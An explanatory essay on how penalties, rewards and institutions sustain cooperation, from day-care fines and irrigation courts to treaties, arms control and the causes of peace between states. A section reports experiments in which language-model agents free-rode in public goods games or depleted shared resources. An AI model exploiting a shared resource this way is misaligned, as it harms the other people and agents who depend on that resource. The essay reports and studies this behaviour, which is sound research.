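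Even a penalty that falls on the right people can backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a 10-shekel fine for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of the staff, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Ten shekels was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting, so a much larger fine would probably have worked.

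Castellón's fines were tiny too, but farmers kept to the rules, perhaps because a first fine served as a warning. A farmer who stole water repeatedly could expect bigger fines, a public hearing and neighbours who no longer trusted him, whereas a Haifa parent could pay the same 10 shekels every afternoon with no further consequences.

### Who pays to punish?

Suppose the other farmers on the lake could fine Steve $3 for every $1 they spent on punishing him. A $300 fine would deter him and cost them $100. If he turned his filter back on, each neighbour would be $1 a month better off. A farmer who paid the whole $100 would need more than eight years to recover it, even if Steve never polluted again. If all 999 neighbours shared the bill, each would pay 10 cents and recover it within days, but each would still prefer to let the other 998 pay.

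Economists call this the second-order free rider problem. It has the same structure as the filter problem, but a farmer saves only 10 cents by not paying toward punishment, compared with $299 by polluting, so a little anger or social pressure could be enough to overcome it. If Steve believed the threat, nobody would have to pay. A group that cannot keep its filters running may still be able to maintain a fund for fining polluters.

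Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings. With Fehr and Gächter's numbers, the punisher spends one token to take three from the target, so the group loses four. An extra token contributed to the project gains the group only 0.6, so each token spent on punishment has to bring in almost seven extra tokens of contributions for the group to break even. This is why groups with punishment often earn less than groups without it in short experiments. Punishment can still raise total earnings if people keep contributing after it stops. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in 2008 that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it when the game lasted 50 rounds instead of ten.

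Rewards avoid the waste of punishment. In the experiment in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007), a reward moved money from one player to another, while a sanction cost both players money. But somebody has to keep paying rewards for as long as people behave well, whereas an effective threat costs nothing until someone tests it.

Real communities have several ways of getting someone to punish rule-breakers, and Ostrom described most of them. Some communities reward the people who do it. In Castellón, the accuser received a third of each fine and the syndic two-thirds, and the Japanese detectives drank the sake they confiscated. In other communities, watching takes almost no effort. In Valencia, the farmer who would lose most if another's turn ran long was already waiting at the next gate. Ostrom added that people who check on others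 also learn how many comply, which they need to know if they restrain themselves only when others do.

Villages can also hire guards, but then they have to collect money to pay them. In Alicante, another Spanish district, farmers exchange scrip for irrigation time. On certain rounds they must pay their share of the running costs before they receive any scrip, so the collector can withhold water from anyone who doesn't pay. The fish farmers can't do this, because nobody can withhold clean water from one farm on a lake.

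In the Kirindi Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, enforcement failed when officials had no stake in the harvest. Local officers once received a share of the crop, which gave them a reason to stop upstream farmers from taking too much water. In 1958 the government replaced them with elected secretaries, who were paid from a fixed charge on every acre, whether or not it was farmed. By the 1970s, no official had acted on any of about 200 reports of stolen water. Several secretaries admitted that they did not take water thieves to court, although they regularly acted against farmers who failed to pay the acreage charge.

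### Language models in the same games

Since 2024, researchers have also run these games with AI language models as the players. Much of the work builds on GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which several copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) both note that most groups of models used up the resource. The second paper attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much, whereas the farmers understood what would happen to their lake.

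In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 experiment in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each that they could contribute to a project that multiplied contributions by 1.6. The copies could not talk to each other, and their labels changed every round so none could build a reputation. Copies in the sanctioning group could spend one token to give another player one token or take away three. Each copy earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

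| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
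| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they contributed less than the four ordinary models. The written explanations from o1-mini included the textbook argument that contributing nothing maximises a player's own payoff when nobody can impose sanctions. Contributions in o1-mini's groups usually fell towards zero.

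The people in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1, while every model rewarded more than it punished. GPT-4o almost always joined the group with sanctions and then hardly ever punished anyone, yet its copies earned the most of any model. The o3-mini copies on the high setting contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o's but earned 37 tokens a round, less than if none of them had contributed or punished at all. This is most likely because they spent so much on punishing each other, though the results for o3-mini on high and o1-preview come from a single run each.

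Other experiments have found that penalties affect models differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. The amount of punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to the amount it gave in the next, so the models were not taking revenge, whereas people in some cities seemed to.

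Letting models write their own rules has worked better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them. The software then put the rules into effect, so it was again a central enforcer that no agent could defy. When fish were plentiful, this arrangement raised the chance that all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five.

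Very little of this carries over to states or companies. A language model loses nothing when its score falls, and it has no voters, shareholders or army. Its training data probably include descriptions of these games and how people play them, so it may be repeating those descriptions. The models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested are also out of date, and newer ones could act differently. The results are more relevant to AI agents that share a resource, such as a limited supply of energy or computing power. Under identical rules, copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than three times as much as copies of o1-mini, so for such agents the choice of model could matter as much as the penalties.

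## Do treaties hold without penalties?

States have no equivalent of the guards and water courts that enforce irrigation rules. Few treaties contain serious penalties, and when a government breaks one, other governments often do very little about it. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether treaties need penalties to hold.

### Helping instead of punishing

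In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993), two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued that treaties mostly don't need penalties to hold. They assumed that states generally tend to keep their agreements, and called this an assumption because they thought nobody could test it by counting cases of compliance and violation. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

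They had practical reasons for the assumption. A state doesn't have to sign a treaty against its interests, and it can shape the wording before it signs. Before the talks that led to the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear the American position with two other departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several White House offices. After so much bargaining at home, few officials want to work out the costs and benefits again. Following the rule becomes routine, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade everyone else.

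The management school holds that most breaches have causes other than cheating, such as a vague treaty, a government's lack of money or trained staff, or economic changes that nobody could control. A fine doesn't help a government that can't afford to inspect its own factories. Chayes and Chayes thought military and economic sanctions were expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. The school instead recommends clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, more openness, and money and technical help for states that fall behind.

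### What high compliance can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that this was weak evidence about penalties. They compared treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, if states sign only treaties they would find easy to keep, they will comply whether or not penalties work. The international whaling convention illustrates this selection problem. Chayes and Chayes note that its members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

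Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two countries share a polluted sea. Every tonne of pollution that either cuts is worth $10 million a year to each of them, and cutting *q* tonnes costs a country *q*²/2 million dollars, so each tonne costs more than the last. With no treaty, each country cuts 10 tonnes, because an eleventh would cost it more than the $10 million it would gain.

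| Cut the treaty requires from each country | What each gains from the treaty | What a country gains by secretly going back to 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tonnes | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 15 tonnes | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 20 tonnes | $50 million | $50 million |

The deepest treaty is worth about five times as much as the shallowest, but the temptation to break it is a hundred times as large. Someone who studied only shallow treaties would find good compliance and almost no punishment, and could easily conclude that punishment was unnecessary.

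Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that would charge each other 100% tariffs without a treaty. A 5% reduction holds if a breach brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

The retaliation in their model is a return to the old tariffs, which is conditional restraint. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that political economists count anything that makes cheating less profitable as a punishment, whereas international lawyers tend to look for penalties in the treaty itself. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "punishment" means. In the shared sea example, even the deepest treaty would hold between two countries with discount factors of 0.5 or more, if each threatened to stop cutting when the other did. The schools disagree in substance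 about treaties where that threat is too weak.

### Rules that became stricter

Downs and colleagues looked at areas where the rules tightened over time to see what happens as treaties get deeper. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization and made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. This strongly suggests that they thought penalties mattered. But this enforcement depended on governments' continued support. By the end of 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeal body that it could no longer hear cases, and governments could again stall a ruling by appealing it.

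The management school's favourite example was oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly every owner complied. An inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the school's belief in openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day in port cost its owner about $20,000. Inspection and punishment improved together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

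Some deep treaties had no penalties. The START agreement of 1991 cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues replied that comparing the cuts with earlier Soviet plans exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. Their argument is less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they also mention, because the two countries destroyed every missile it covered, under each other's inspection, before the Soviet Union dissolved. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy by 1987, so their argument partly applies to this treaty too, but penalties were clearly not the only way to get a deep agreement.

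Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of a set of environmental agreements (how much they asked of states) and their enforcement. This fits the idea that states add penalties when they ask more of each other, but it doesn't show that the demanding agreements would have failed without penalties. Downs and colleagues also conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

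### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tried to answer this question with statistics. The team found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, 82 of them detailed enough to combine. Mathieu Poirier, a team member, told Nautilus that they analysed 53 treaties. The table uses the counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

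| Field | Treaties | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms | Measurable effect in the intended direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency had no such association.

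This is weaker evidence against the management school than it first appears, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, and both were environmental. Two treaties are a small basis for advice about treaties in general, however many studies looked at them, and they provide no direct evidence about security. More than half of the trade and finance treaties also had no enforcement mechanisms, though the field as a whole did well. A country can usually withdraw trade benefits from a cheat without harming everyone else, so conditional restraint may be enough in that field.

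The selection problem affects these results too. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child performed worst and was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. If so, some of the apparent harm could reflect which governments signed rather than what the treaty did. They also found larger effects in studies that measured from the date of signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force, and concluded that negotiating a treaty changes how governments think. Chayes and Chayes would agree, but governments may equally sign after they have decided to change.

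Researchers can try to correct for this. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept its Article VIII promise not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that accepting it changed what governments did. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein adjusted statistically for which governments chose to accept it and concluded that the effect was smaller. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there is none, especially with only five environmental treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman say the evidence needs to improve.

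### How many countries can an agreement hold?

Even the threat to stop cooperating loses much of its force when many countries are involved. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements would survive if the remaining members acted only in their own interest after a country left.

For example, a filtering pact with 301 members on the lake earns each of them $1 a month. If one left, the other 300 would earn nothing by filtering and might as well stop. The leaver would then lose its dollar, so no member has a reason to leave. With 302 members, each earns $2, but one that left would earn $301, because the remaining 301 would still earn more if they all kept filtering than if they all stopped. The pact therefore settles at 301 members, while the 699 farms outside it earn $301 each.

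| Monthly cost of a filter | Members of the stable pact | What the lake earns | What it would earn if everyone filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 51 | $48,450 | $950,000 |
| $300 | 301 | $210,700 | $700,000 |
| $900 | 901 | $90,100 | $100,000 |

When filters cost $900, nearly every farm joins the pact, but even full cooperation would earn each farm only $100. When filters cost $50, full cooperation would earn far more, but the pact captures about 5% of that gain. Barrett similarly concluded that an agreement among countries can hold many members mainly when it improves little on having no agreement. If members can also choose how much to cut, and their costs rise as in the shared sea example, at most three countries stay in, however many share the problem. Governments can attract more members by asking less of each one, so they usually have to choose between many members and deep cuts.

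### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 seems to have achieved both wide participation and deep cuts. Its members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and later agreed to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

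The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in CFCs with countries outside it. An outsider lost little trade while the membership was small, but lost more as its suppliers and customers joined. Barrett later argued that trade restrictions of this kind can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

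Downs and colleagues, however, noted that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and quoted Barrett's view that the protocol might not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway. That criticism fits the original target of halving production by the end of the 1990s better than it fits the later complete phase-out.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have usually responded to breaches with a mixture of help and pressure. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and helped to pay for closing the factories that made them. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell, without any other country cutting off trade. The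 Chinese case arguably supports the management school.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It had no trade restrictions, so the United States lost no trade by staying out. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for that period. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, well short of its target, and Japan and Russia declined to take on second targets. The countries that remained met their first targets, helped by purchases of credits and the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe after 1990, but global emissions kept rising.

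Montreal and Kyoto make a poor comparison. A few companies made most CFCs and had substitutes within reach, and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered nearly the whole world economy. Adding Montreal's trade restrictions to Kyoto would have raised the cost of staying out, but it would not have made Kyoto's cuts as cheap as Montreal's.

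### A club with a tariff

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus worked out how large a trade penalty might have to be. Members of his club would each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. If a country expected to lose $5 billion a year by joining and exported $200 billion in goods to the club, a 2% tariff would come to $4 billion, less than the loss from joining, and a 3% tariff would come to $6 billion, more than that loss.

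Nordhaus divided the world into 15 countries and regions in his model and tested tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that achieved much was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, and at $50 it took about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff left most of the world outside. Deeper cuts therefore needed heavier penalties, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

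Unlike the fines on the lake, which cost the punishers money, a modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb some of the cost. Club members would therefore have a reason to carry out their threat. Nordhaus recognised that governments would have to change trade law to allow the scheme. He also assumed that non-members would not retaliate with tariffs. If large exporters did retaliate, members would lose much of the tariff's benefit.

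### Do penalties frighten states away?

Penalties can make a treaty's members more likely to comply, but they can also discourage governments from joining. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to a government, which thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a crisis will force it to break the rules. With a penalty of 40, it expects to lose 8 a year, so it signs. With a penalty of 60, it expects to lose 12, so it stays out. Some theorists, whom Downs calls transformationalists, also argue that threats make members treat one another as adversaries. They would begin with a soft agreement that nearly everyone can join, and rely on discussion and shared information to deepen it over time.

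Downs replied with data from 21 environmental agreements. He concluded that soft agreements do not reliably deepen in this way, and that enforcement hinders later growth in membership less than its critics claim. Losing the least reliable states may be worthwhile if the rest can then agree on stricter rules. In the earlier paper, Downs and colleagues had admitted that they did not know whether governments must choose between a deep agreement and a large one.

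Leaders may want weak penalties. A government that favours free trade knows it may one day need to protect a powerful industry before an election, so it prefers a penalty high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to bear when necessary. If so, weak enforcement is partly governments' own choice, and they will resist advice to strengthen it.

The objection applies to penalties that fall only on members. Montreal's trade restrictions and Nordhaus's tariff fall on outsiders, so they give countries a reason to join. They also coerce countries that never agreed to them, as the King of the Lake coerced Mike. They depend on members having something valuable to withhold, which is harder to arrange in military matters.

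### Germ weapons and poison gas

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for all its members, but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave its other members no way to check. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

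Governments that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 agreed to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. The treaty also restricted trade in some chemicals with non-members. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. Inspectors had much less success with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared stocks, but its forces later used chlorine and sarin. In 2021 the other members imposed a very small penalty by taking away Syria's voting rights.

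Comparing the biological and chemical weapons treaties suggests that inspection helps, but the chemical treaty also had an easier task. A government can make biological agents in a small laboratory with equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors would have struggled to find the Soviet biological weapons programme. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the two countries with the largest stocks already wanted to get rid of them.

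### Battleships and warheads

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and no penalties, yet the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships and limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20%, and two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato* as a violation, but Japan began building her in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

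Vague wording explains some of these cases, and the United States claimed that another clause allowed it the extra tonnage. But poverty and confusion cannot explain systematic, secret breaches by Japan, one of the world's leading shipbuilders. The management school argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces what a cheat can expect to gain. The strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" had already raised the difficulty that discovery may not deter a cheat who expects no response. American officials suspected some of Japan's breaches and did little about them.

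Even so, the limits on battleships held for about 14 years, probably because rivals could count battleships more easily than they could weigh cruisers. The limits ended legally after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, for which it owed no penalty.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, also ended without a penalty. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), both sides said they were still keeping to the limits. If they were telling the truth, they practiced conditional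 restraint for three years with very little verification. But both had satellites to watch each other and enough weapons to deter an attack, so neither had much to gain by adding a few more.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads. China refused, and Russia wanted Britain and France to be covered. As with Mike on the lake, two countries are reluctant to bind themselves while a third is free to build. A penalty for breaking New START would not have solved this problem, because the United States objected to the treaty's terms as well as the risk of Russian cheating.

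Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin complained about the delay (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought. These shared aims do not limit the number of warheads any country can have.

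## What has kept states from war?

The United States and Russia did not go to war when New START expired, but each still keeps hundreds of nuclear missiles ready to fire at the other. Few people would call that a stable peace. The economist Kenneth Boulding used the term in 1978 for a situation in which war is so unlikely that it "does not really enter the calculations of any of the people involved" (quoted in de Macedo Braga, Babo and Romaniuk, *Stable Peace*).

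The political scientist George (2000), in *Democracy and Peace*, sorted peaceful relationships by how much they depend on military threats.

| Kind of peace | What military threats do | George's example |
|---|---|---|
| Precarious | One crisis after another requires alerts, deployments and explicit threats | India and Pakistan over many years |
| Conditional | The known ability to retaliate is usually enough, with explicit threats only in rare crises | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War |
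| Stable | Neither side uses or considers them, even in serious disputes | Most of Western Europe |

On this scale, a peace that holds because each side fears an attack is not stable, however long it lasts. But George excludes only military threats, so a stable peace can still involve other kinds of coercion. As an example of how states at stable peace handle a serious dispute, George gives the Suez crisis of 1956, when President Eisenhower threatened Britain with economic sanctions to make it withdraw its troops from Egypt. Stable peace is also compatible with central enforcement. Two towns in the same country make no plans to attack each other, and they have a government over them both. A peace that no longer needs force may also have needed it to begin.

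It can be hard to tell whether a peace is stable. In *Policy Planks for Stable Peace*, Brauer illustrates Boulding's thinking with a bridge, which stands or falls depending on both its strength and the load on it. Peace between two states that have never had much to quarrel about is untested, like a bridge that has carried no traffic. George suggests checking whether either state's army still draws up serious plans for fighting the other. If so, the peace may depend on deterrence. He leaves open whether Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, would pass this test.

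### Has war declined?

Scholars disagree about how much peace there is to explain. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has declined, but his claim about war is narrower than some critics assume. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he explained that the "Long Peace" means that wars between great powers and between developed countries have nearly disappeared since 1945. He doubted that this was luck, because governments had also come to spend a smaller share of national income on their armies, conscripts served for less time, and developed countries had stopped planning for wars with one another. He did not claim that such wars had become impossible.

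Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the lull could be luck, using 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then kept the dates of all the wars and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the historical record. In 62% of these simulated histories, at least 64 years passed with five or fewer large wars, so chance alone would usually produce a lull like the real one. In the same model, any given century has a 43% chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

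This is a weak test, though. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before statisticians could rule out luck by their usual standard. A test that needs more than 150 years of relative peace to detect a change can't show that nothing has changed, and Clauset concluded only that any change was not dramatic. He also counted wars across the whole world, so France and Germany could have stopped fighting for good without changing his totals much.

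Measuring war deaths as a share of world population makes the past look more violent. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. By their middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people and the Second World War killed 73 million, but the rebellion killed about 5.4% of the people then alive and the world war about 3.2%. The 13 million may be ten times too high, because it comes from tax records and the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count taxpayers. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. They also estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record may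 not include one.

Other methods do find that wars became less deadly. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled wars of all sizes rather than only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of the change. The date is uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely candidates.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that the median rate at which states start conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside the two world wars, and then fell by more than half, according to a passage from his book *Only the Dead* (2019) quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). That is hard to reconcile with centuries of steady progress, but a review published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objected that Pinker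 never claimed steady progress. Braumoeller also worried about how large wars can become. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he put the chance that a new war would be as devastating to soldiers as the First World War at 2%. If new wars keep beginning every 1.9 years, as in Clauset's data, the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 65%.

Lulls have misled people before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that the steady decline of war was obvious to anyone who had skimmed Europe's history. In July 2020, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter, 2020) noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and that there had been no gap that long since before Napoleon. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 months later.

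Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. It usually counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, and most of the eight were much smaller than the war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, observed that several dormant border disputes had become violent, so some of the earlier quiet was not stable peace. But neither Uppsala University nor Africanews' *Interethnic conflicts* (2026) names a conflict between two Western European countries. The new data are evidence against the idea that war is fading everywhere, but they don't explain why it has disappeared between some states that used to fight regularly.

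### Fear of nuclear weapons

Many strategists credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who thought fear of nuclear war had made the chance of war between the two Cold War blocs "practically nil". Under nuclear deterrence, the states themselves threaten to punish an attack.

Nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of it can deter an attack. Suppose a conquest would be worth $100 billion to a state and a nuclear war would cost it $50 trillion. The state should hold back if it thinks the conquest has more than a 1 in 500 chance of leading to nuclear war. An attacker would therefore have to be almost certain that its victim would not retaliate, even though a government whose own cities are in ruins might see no point in destroying someone else's.

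Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had made little difference. The Soviet Union and the United States had just won a terrible war, were fairly content with the result, and did not want to fight another like it. He compared the weapons to the added height of a fiftieth-floor window for people who would never jump from the fifth. His argument is persuasive about two satisfied powers, but the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Both explanations rely heavily on fear of a ruinous war, and both predict that the Cold War would stay cold, so that case can't decide between them.

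India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and fought again in May 2025. Nuclear weapons have not stopped them from fighting, though they may have kept the fighting small. That would be important, because *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) found that escalation is necessary to explain the sizes of wars over the past 200 years. Reiter thinks American mediation also did a lot to limit escalation in South Asia in 1999 and 2002.

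Deterrence can also fail by accident. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

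Decades without a nuclear war do not show that the risk is tiny. If the chance of one had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one until now. At that rate, a nuclear war would be more likely than not over any 70-year period. Nuclear weapons may have given the great powers a long peace, but that peace depends on every alarm and every crisis ending without nuclear war.

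### A dominant power

A single powerful state might keep the peace by protecting its allies and punishing attackers, like a King of the Lake who also owned the biggest farm. The United States has played this role for Western Europe and Japan since 1945. Countries under its protection had less reason to arm against one another, and the United States could also restrain them, as it did at Suez.

Braumoeller told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an international order (a security arrangement led by one or more major powers and justified by shared principles) tends to reduce conflict among its members. The Soviet bloc was also relatively peaceful, though he added that this peace existed "under threat of force". Soviet tanks put down revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A peace that only an enforcer maintains can end when the enforcer collapses, as it did when the Soviet Union fell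 and two of its republics, Armenia and Azerbaijan, went to war with each other.

Braumoeller also found more conflict between members of different orders than within each order. His laboratory's simulations did not support his first explanation, that forming rival groups caused the extra conflict. States may form orders because the world is already becoming dangerous. Either way, a dominant power can keep peace among its friends and still fight elsewhere, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq.

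If American power has kept the peace, conflict should increase as that power recedes. The news site Lebanon24 reported in June 2026 that Therese Pettersson of Uppsala University linked the recent rise in conflict partly to the United States acting less clearly as the world's policeman. She also blamed less effective diplomacy, and said the upward trend began too long ago to be one administration's fault.

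An outside power can be better at stopping a fight than at settling the dispute behind it. In July 2025 President Trump told Thailand and Cambodia that he would make no trade deals with them while they were fighting over their border. They agreed to a ceasefire within days, but fighting resumed in December.

### Kant's alternative

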